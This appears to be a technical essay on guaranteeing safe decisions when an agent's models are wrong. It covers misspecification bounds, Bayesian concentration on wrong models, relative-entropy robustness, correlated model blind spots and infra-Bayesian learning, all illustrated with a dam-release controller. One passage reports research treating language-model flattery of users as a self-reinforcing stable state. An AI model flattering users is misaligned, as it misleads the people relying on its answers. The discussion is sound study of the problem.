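Suppose the truth is within total variation distance *d* of some model in the set, so the two never differ by more than *d* in the probability they give to an event. Suppose also that the default has a known value and that the utilities of the action's outcomes span a range *R*. Then

true gain ≥ worst predicted gain − *d*·*R*.

Moving at most *d* of probability between outcomes turns the model's distribution into the true one. This changes the expected utility by at most *d*·*R*, and the gain under the model is at least the worst predicted gain.

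With only the nine ordinary models in the set, the worst predicted gain from the release is 1. Utilities run from −1,000 to 1, so *R* is 1,001, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least zero only if *d* is at most 1/1001. Any larger *d* would allow a burst probability that makes the true gain negative. If the models may also be wrong about the default, the two errors can add up, so the bound subtracts 2*dR* and the guarantee requires *d* to be at most 1/2002.

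A designer who expects errors of size *d* can require a predicted gain of at least *d*·*R* instead of zero. With *d* = 1%, the release would need a predicted gain of about 10, much as it did under contamination with ε = 0.01. But *d* is hard to know. A very close fit to the data keeps it small for actions the agent has tried. By Pinsker's inequality, which *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) uses, *d* is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. Guaranteeing that *d* is at most 1/1001 this way requires a relative entropy of at most about two millionths.

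### Which wrong model the data favour

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where Bayesian updating leads when no model is true. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a simple version for a finite list of models and independent observations from one fixed distribution. The posterior weight of the model closest to the truth in relative entropy tends to 1, provided that no other model is equally close and that every model has a positive prior weight and a finite relative entropy from the truth.

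Each observation multiplies the ratio of two models' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it. On average, the logarithm of the weight ratio between models *m*₁ and *m*₂ therefore changes by

*D*(truth, *m*₂) − *D*(truth, *m*₁)

per observation. If *m*₁ is closer to the truth, its lead grows exponentially in the long run. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer families of models, under further conditions.

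Berk showed that when several models tie for closest, the weight ends up on the tied models but need not settle on one of them. Suppose a coin is fair, and one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 while the other gives it 0.6. Nearly all the weight is usually on one model, but it keeps switching between them, however long the tosses continue.

"Closest" here means closest on the data the agent has seen. In the next example, every release so far has been small.

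| | Chance that a small release floods a field | Chance that a large release bursts the dam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 10% | 5% |
| Model A | 12% | 0% |
| Model B | 20% | 5% |

If A and B start with equal weights, B typically has only about a thousandth of A's weight after 200 small releases, because of its errors about fields. With the usual utilities, a large release has a gain of +1 under A and about −49 under B. The true gain is also about −49, since B is right about the dam. A controller that uses both models refuses the large release, but it makes the release once trimming has removed B.

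*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls a set correctly specified only if a single model in it matches the truth for every available action, so B's accuracy about large releases isn't enough. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that even without a true model, the posterior can still be interpreted as the best compromise between staying close to the prior and fitting the data. But the likelihood measures fit without accounting for how much harm an error would do.

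### Which guarantees fail

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) uses the coin with a true probability of heads of 0.6 and two models that put it at 0.4 and 0.9. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, winning or losing 1 on each bet. The 0.4 model is closer to the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.08, compared with 0.31 for the 0.9 model. An ordinary Bayesian agent therefore ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average.

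An agent that requires both models to agree does not bet, because each bet has a negative gain under one of them. If it instead keeps only its most probable models, using Cohen and Hutter's rule with β = 0.95 and equal prior weights, then after about 13 tosses it will typically have dropped the 0.9 model and started betting on tails. The true environment was in the hull of the original set but is outside the hull of the trimmed set.

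The theorem that the true model probably stays in the set holds only if that model has some prior weight. The designer can't simply substitute the closest model, because the proof requires that the reciprocal of the model's weight not rise on average. For the 0.4 model, it rises by an average of 21% on the first toss. Cohen and Hutter's bound on unprecedented events divides by the true model's prior weight, so it gives no limit when that weight is zero.

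*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* notes that, with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. A guardrail built on this result would limit the risk predicted by those theories, but the true risk could be higher.

Berk's result also takes the data as given, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly samples a model from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. In the paper's example, a firm has two models of demand, one recommending a high price and the other a low one. If sales at each price favour the model that recommends that price, the firm eventually sticks to one price, possibly the wrong one. If they favour the other model instead, the firm switches between prices forever.

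*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies related theory to language models. It treats flattery of users as a possible stable state, in which a mistaken belief makes flattery seem best and the feedback on flattering answers supports that belief. In experiments on six model families, safe behaviour appeared only within narrow ranges of rewards. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design which beliefs an AI system can hold, as well as its rewards. Developers of a cautious agent should therefore choose its models with care, since more data from the agent's own behaviour may not correct them.

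### Adding doubt to each model

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues keep the unanimity rule but allow for error in every model. In the most tractable version of their theory, an option's value under a model *q* is the minimum, over all probability distributions *p*, of

EU(option, *p*) + λ·*D*(*p*, *q*).

This is the relative-entropy penalty mentioned earlier, applied around every model instead of only around a single reference model. A lower λ means more fear of error. One option is at least as good as another if its adjusted value is at least as high under every model in the set. The adjusted value is the exponential formula from the previous section with *a* = 1/λ, applied to the outcomes within one model.

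Suppose the chance of a burst is one in a million under each of the nine reservoir models. Releasing the water has a gain of 0.999 under every model, so ordinary unanimity permits it. At λ = 100, the worst distribution raises the chance of a burst to about 2.2%, which lowers the adjusted value to −1.2, so the controller keeps the gates shut. It would release the water if λ were above about 110.

This rule gives a guarantee that weakens gradually as the models get worse. If the default has a known value, any action that passes has a true gain of at least

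−λ·*D*(truth, nearest model),

because the truth is one of the distributions in the minimum. With λ = 200 and a relative entropy of 0.01, the expected loss is at most 2. But if the models give a burst zero probability and the truth doesn't, the relative entropy is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The default can also lose its protection when its value is uncertain, because the rule may use one worst distribution for the action and another for the default.

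Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call an agent *misspecification neutral* if it follows its models whenever they all agree. Among the complete rankings in their main theory, only maxmin has this property. But an agent that fears its models are wrong can still follow them on simple bets. If a flood is at least as likely as a drought under every model, an agent using the relative-entropy version weakly prefers a bet on the flood to the same bet on the drought.

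If λ stays fixed, adding models can still only remove permitted actions. But in the working-paper version, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that a larger set may make the decision maker less afraid that all the models are wrong. The resulting higher λ could permit actions that were blocked under the smaller set.

### Letting the fear depend on past fit

Lanzani makes λ depend on how well the models have explained the past. The agent averages the adjusted values by posterior weight and sets

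1/λ = (shortfall in fit) / (*c*·*t*),

where *t* is the number of observations and *c* is a constant that the designer chooses. The shortfall is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the best distribution in a broader class than under the agent's best model. If one of the models is true, 1/λ tends to zero and the agent comes to trust its models. In an earlier version of the paper, Lanzani suggests seeing this as a smooth way to widen or narrow the set of models as evidence arrives.

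In the coin example, the shortfall settles at about 0.081 per toss. Betting on tails looks worse than staying out once 1/λ exceeds about 0.405, so the agent eventually stays out if *c* is below 0.2. With a larger *c*, it keeps losing money on tails.

Lanzani proves that, in a class of problems, a suitable *c* keeps the agent's long-run average payoff at most slightly below what it could have guaranteed itself, and close to the best possible if some model is nearly right about every action. The right *c* can differ between problems. Rules that always react much more strongly or much more weakly to poor fit fail to provide one of these guarantees in some problems.

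The conditions exclude the most worrying case for the reservoir, because they require the same model to be the unique closest one whichever action the agent takes. This rules out bandit problems, where each action reveals only its own results. The controller also applies a single level of concern to every action, so a long record of well-explained small releases would make it less cautious about a large one. A long-run average can also recover after a disaster that does permanent damage to a town.

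The agent's behaviour may not settle either. In Lanzani's application to central banks, the models explain the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned that they are misspecified and turns to a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank becomes more concerned and returns to the conservative one. A controller that alternated between small and large releases in this way would repeatedly take the risk it had learned to avoid.

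### Agreement among wrong models

Whether agreement is evidence of safety depends on how often the models would all approve a dangerous action. Suppose one proposed release in ten would burst the dam, and the models always approve a safe release. Each model also approves 24% of the dangerous ones. The table gives the chance that a unanimously approved release is dangerous. In the last column, the models all approve the same 5% of dangerous releases and err independently on the rest.

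| Models that all approve | All errors independent | Shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.64% |
| 10 | 7 in 100 million | 0.55% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.55% |

The release is worthwhile only if the chance of a burst is at most about 0.1%. Four models are enough to meet that limit if their errors are independent, but no number is enough if they all have the shared blind spot. Similarly, adding more reward models soon stops helping when their errors are correlated.

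Shared blind spots are likely when models come from the same code or the same data. Selecting models by past fit can make this problem worse. The remaining models agree about small releases partly because the agent removed the ones that disagreed. Their agreement about a large release may come from a shared assumption that the data haven't tested. Agreement can also keep that assumption from being tested. Dai and colleagues find that when both models recommend the same action, their agent soon almost stops trying the other action.

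Engineers could estimate the blind spot by running the models on past dam failures that were not used to build them. To be 95% confident that it is small enough for the release to be worthwhile, they would need about 330 such failures, each predicted by at least one model. Those failures would also have to resemble the one they fear, and there may be none that do if the release is larger than any before it.

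## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and learning with convex sets of environments

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, so an agent can know something true about the environment without having a true model of it. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, and learns from experience which hypotheses it can rely on. The theory's guarantees don't require an exact model, but they cover average performance and don't rule out occasional disasters.

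### Hypotheses that leave something open

This section uses *environment* for what earlier sections called a "model", which specifies every probability. A *hypothesis* here is a closed convex set of environments. It is true if it contains the real environment, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is 0. Its set contains all the distributions that assign this probability 1, whatever they predict about the even-numbered bits. Those bits may follow a rule too complex for any computer. A Bayesian agent would also need probabilities for the even-numbered bits, and could consider only rules simple enough for it to calculate. Kosoy objects that such an agent is falsely certain that the world is computationally simple.

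Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how an agent can lose money this way. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one to ask Bob, who can refuse to bet, or bet on an answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But Omega knows what Bob will answer and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only if he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average.

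Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that fixes the 50% chances but leaves open how Omega picks the question. Every bet has a negative worst case under this hypothesis, so she refuses to bet. An agent that follows the unanimity rule, with not betting as its default, would also refuse.

### Regret in a two-action example

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) turned this idea into a learning problem, now called a *robust bandit*. In each round the agent picks an action. An adversary, whose choices may depend on the whole history, then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary stands for everything that the hypothesis doesn't describe, so the real environment need not be hostile.

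The *guaranteed reward* of an action under a hypothesis *h* is the lowest expected reward that *h* allows for it. Let *V*(*h*) be the highest guaranteed reward of any action. The agent's *regret* over *T* rounds is

*T* · *V*(*h*) − expected total reward.

This compares the agent with someone who knows that *h* is true but not what the adversary will do. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if a single policy makes worst-case regret per round shrink towards zero as *T* grows, for every hypothesis in the class.

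*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two levers, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The middle row of the table gives the paper's intervals for the chance of a payment, and the other two rows add a broader and a narrower hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Chance that lever A pays | Chance that lever B pays | Best guaranteed reward |
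| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4, from B |
| Narrow | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6, from A |

Suppose A always pays with probability 0.65 and B with probability 0.5, so all three hypotheses are true. An agent that pulls B a thousand times earns about 500. That is 100 more than the middle hypothesis guarantees but 100 less than the narrow one does, and the shortfall grows as the agent keeps pulling B. A policy that learns all three hypotheses must therefore switch to A. The broad hypothesis doesn't affect this choice, because it guarantees zero and every policy earns at least that.

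Appel and Kosoy (2025) conclude in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns, on average, at least roughly the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. The agent doesn't have to refute the broad hypotheses first, so it avoids the belief inertia described earlier. If lever A later drops to 0.3, the narrow hypothesis becomes false but the middle one is still true, and the agent has to go back to B to keep its regret low.

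These agents use maxmin, but learning the narrow hypothesis would not be enough for an agent that requires unanimity. With B as the default, switching to A could still lose 0.2 per pull, because the narrow hypothesis allows B to pay with probability as high as 0.8. The agent would need a hypothesis that also capped this probability at 0.6.

### Weighted mixtures and unweighted unions

An agent with several hypotheses needs a way to combine them. In a *weighted mixture*, each hypothesis has a prior weight, and the score of an action is

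*w*₁ · (worst case under *h*₁) + … + *w*ₖ · (worst case under *h*ₖ).

Kosoy explains on AXRP that one can also merge the hypotheses into a single convex set, which contains every prior-weighted average formed by taking one environment from each hypothesis. In an *unweighted union*, the agent pools the environments from all the hypotheses and takes the worst case over the pool.

Suppose tonight's reservoir release has the usual gain of 1 under an ordinary hypothesis and −1,000 under a contrived one. A mixture of the two blocks the release only if the contrived hypothesis has a weight above 1/1001, the same threshold as in ordinary averaging. A union has no weights, so the contrived hypothesis always blocks the release.

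If we replace the contrived hypothesis with a very broad one, anything may happen under it, whatever the controller does. In a mixture, this broad hypothesis has the same worst case for the release and the default, so it cancels out under maxmin but not under unanimity. The same is true of ε-contamination.

| How the agent decides | "This release bursts the dam" | "Anything may happen, whatever the controller does" |
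| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture, maxmin | blocks above a weight of 1/1001 | doesn't block |
| Mixture merged into one set, unanimity | blocks above a weight of 1/1001 | blocks above a weight of 1/1001 |
| Union, maxmin | blocks | makes all actions tie |
| Union, unanimity | blocks | blocks |

A designer can nest the two methods, using a mixture for questions where weights seem reasonable and a union for the rest. Choosing between them matters as much as choosing the hypotheses, because the agent will reject an action if it looks worse than the default under even one hypothesis added through a union.

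### Updating without abandoning the plan

Maxmin agents have trouble with new evidence. Suppose the reservoir controller will receive a forecast, which is wet or dry with equal probability. It has one hypothesis, containing two environments and their mixtures, with these values:

| Environment | If dry | Release if wet | Hold if wet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

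Before the forecast, a plan to release if the forecast is wet is worth 0.5 in both environments. A plan to hold is worth 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, so the controller plans to release, which has the better worst case. The forecast then turns out wet. If the controller updates each environment by Bayes' rule and ignores the dry case, releasing has a worst case of 0 and holding has a worst case of 0.6, so it holds, contrary to its plan.

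The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal by keeping two extra numbers for each distribution μ: a scale λ and an *offset* *b*. The distribution then values a plan at λ times the plan's expected utility, plus *b*. When the agent observes an event, it

1. keeps only the part of λμ that is consistent with the event, and
2. adds to *b* the expected utility that the plan would have earned had the event not happened.

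The agent then rescales the whole set so that a plan worth 0 everywhere still scores 0 and one worth 1 everywhere still scores 1. In the example, the offsets before rescaling are 0.5 for the first environment and 0 for the second, and both scales are 0.5. Releasing is again worth 0.5 in both environments, while holding is worth 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, so the controller releases as planned. The scale also reduces the influence of distributions under which the evidence was unlikely. When the set contains a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

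This property, *dynamic consistency*, is a drawback for a designer who wants every action to be defensible on its own. The controller releases the water because environment 1 would have given a high reward in dry weather, even though releasing it is the worse action in that environment tonight.

The unanimity rule doesn't need an offset. If two plans differ only on wet nights, their dry-weather values cancel within each environment. One plan's gain over the other before the forecast is then the probability of a wet forecast times its gain after a wet forecast, so the sign stays the same.

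### How fast an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for a wide range of robust problems. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of how the environment behaves. It randomises its actions so that, for each hypothesis, either regret under that hypothesis is low or the results will soon help distinguish it from the estimate. A hypothesis counts as close to the estimate if the estimate nearly fits inside it, so a broad hypothesis can stay compatible with very specific data.

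One application is to tasks that an agent repeats in *episodes* of *H* steps, moving among *S* states with *A* actions available in each. Over *T* episodes, the regret is at most of order

*H*√(*S*³*AT*),

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3). With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps that each pay at most 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below the largest possible regret after 4,000 episodes and the old one after 40,000. With 100 states the old bound is tighter until about 400 million episodes. The new algorithm also takes too much computation to be practical, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm can have regret of order √*T* here.

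They measure regret against the guaranteed reward because the usual alternative, the best policy in hindsight, is too demanding. An earlier theorem shows that, for some robust problems, regret against that policy must grow exponentially with episode length.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case that a computer can handle efficiently. In this case, actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, one equation could require the water in two channels to add up to the amount released, without fixing how it divides between them. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions only just touch the edge of the ball of outcomes.

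Their learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do better than order √*T*, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with the same limit. But Kosoy and Pathak show that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so efficient learners for those almost certainly don't exist. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use rich hypotheses about the real world, although a practical system might use approximations.

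A simpler version of the learner plays one action for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average doesn't fit its current guess about which outcomes are possible, it widens the guess just enough to include it. Then it plays the action with the best worst case under the new guess. The regret is of order *n* + *T*/√*n*, which is smallest when *n* is about *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the better algorithm.

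The learner starts with a narrow, optimistic guess about which outcomes are possible, then assumes the worst of them. If the guess allows no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action to find out what happens. A unanimity rule over a wide initial set instead blocks an untried action until the agent has a reason to think it safe.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems with finitely many outcomes. It stores only the extreme points of its convex set, each with a scale and an offset. At every step it picks the policy with the best worst case from a list of candidates, then updates on the result. When they gave it a single distribution, it matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly in four test environments.

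With the middle row's intervals for the two levers, the agent always pulls B and never falls more than 0.3 per pull behind the better lever, while an agent that always pulls A can fall 0.5 behind. The classical agents in this test were easy to beat because each was certain of one extreme environment. According to the paper, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the intervals would also choose B.

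They also tried a small version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. When the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the agent followed the best policy and took only the closed box. The agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tested its decisions rather than its learning.

The most informative experiment has two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm is a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but combined the risky and non-risky cases in an unweighted union. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here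 compares each agent with one that knows the true world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

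These figures fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically kept pulling that arm until the first catastrophe. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times out of 100. It never learned that the better arm was harmless, because it avoided that arm in case the world was risky.

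Here a single model again vetoes an action, this time in a working program. With a weight *w* on the risky hypothesis, the better arm would score about 0.7 − 10*w* against 0.3 for the other, so a mixture would choose it whenever *w* was below 4%. But a mixture of exact environments is a Bayesian prior, and would fail as any badly chosen prior can if the designer set *w* to 1% in a world that was nearly always risky. The union avoids this failure by ignoring all weights, including well-chosen ones. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time, and they leave extending the method to larger problems for future work.

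### Why average over hypotheses but assume the worst within them?

Critics in online discussions find it odd that the agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses but not to the environments inside them. Defenders answer that the exact environment is too complicated for anyone to list, but some simple partial descriptions of it are probably true, and a prior can reasonably favour the simpler ones. The regret bounds above don't need a prior, since they hold for each hypothesis separately. This seems a good answer, but the designer must still supply descriptions that are true and narrow enough to be useful.

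The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open. This is the reply to those who ask why it should assume the worst at all, when nobody plans around the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds. Another hypothesis can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that it holds. Assuming the worst also gives a lower bound on the agent's reward whenever a hypothesis is true, which assuming the best would not.

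A more worrying objection is that a pessimistic agent might destroy resources to keep them from being used against it. Suppose burning a fuel reserve lowers utility by 10. Under a contrived hypothesis, an enemy will use the fuel to lower utility by 1,000 unless the agent burns it first. An agent that maximizes expected utility over a mixture of the ordinary and contrived hypotheses burns the fuel if the contrived one has a weight above about 1%. An agent that applies maxmin to their union always burns it, because a worst case of −10 is better than one of −1,000. Unlike maxmin, the unanimity rule compares each action with a default. If the default is to leave the fuel alone, the agent does so, because burning it is worse than the default under the ordinary hypothesis.

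### Irreversible mistakes

Suppose pressing one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 in every later round, pressing the other gives 0 forever, and the agent's two hypotheses disagree about which is which. No policy has low regret under both hypotheses, so the class isn't learnable. Researchers call such choices *traps*. The robust-bandit results avoid traps by assuming that the same actions are available in every round, whatever the agent did before. That assumption fails when an action can cause irreversible damage, such as a burst dam.

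Even when the agent can recover from every mistake, low regret still allows many mistakes. If each night is scored from 0 to 1 and a burst loses the full point, regret of order √*T* allows roughly 100 bursts in 10,000 nights.

Good luck can weaken the guarantee further. Under the middle hypothesis in the lever example, regret is measured against a reward of only 0.4 per pull. If lever B yields 0.8 for the first 500 pulls, the agent is 200 ahead, and could then pull lever A at 0.3 for 2,000 rounds before its regret rose above zero. One critic compares this to touching a hot stove again after some unrelated good news. Defenders reply that a sensible algorithm would return to lever A only if some plausible hypothesis made it look worthwhile, but they concede that the regret bound alone doesn't prevent this behavior.

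Cohen and Kosoy discussed this difference when infra-Bayesianism first appeared. Cohen and Hutter had designed an agent that applies maxmin to its most probable models, and Cohen thought the two approaches were very similar. Kosoy answered that Cohen uses pessimism to avoid traps but assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy said, drops that assumption and mostly leaves traps aside. Cohen accepted this description of the proofs but pointed out that the two agents choose their actions in much the same way. Kosoy agreed that it might be possible to merge the two approaches. The reservoir controller would need such a combination, since it has no exact model of the river and cannot undo a flood.
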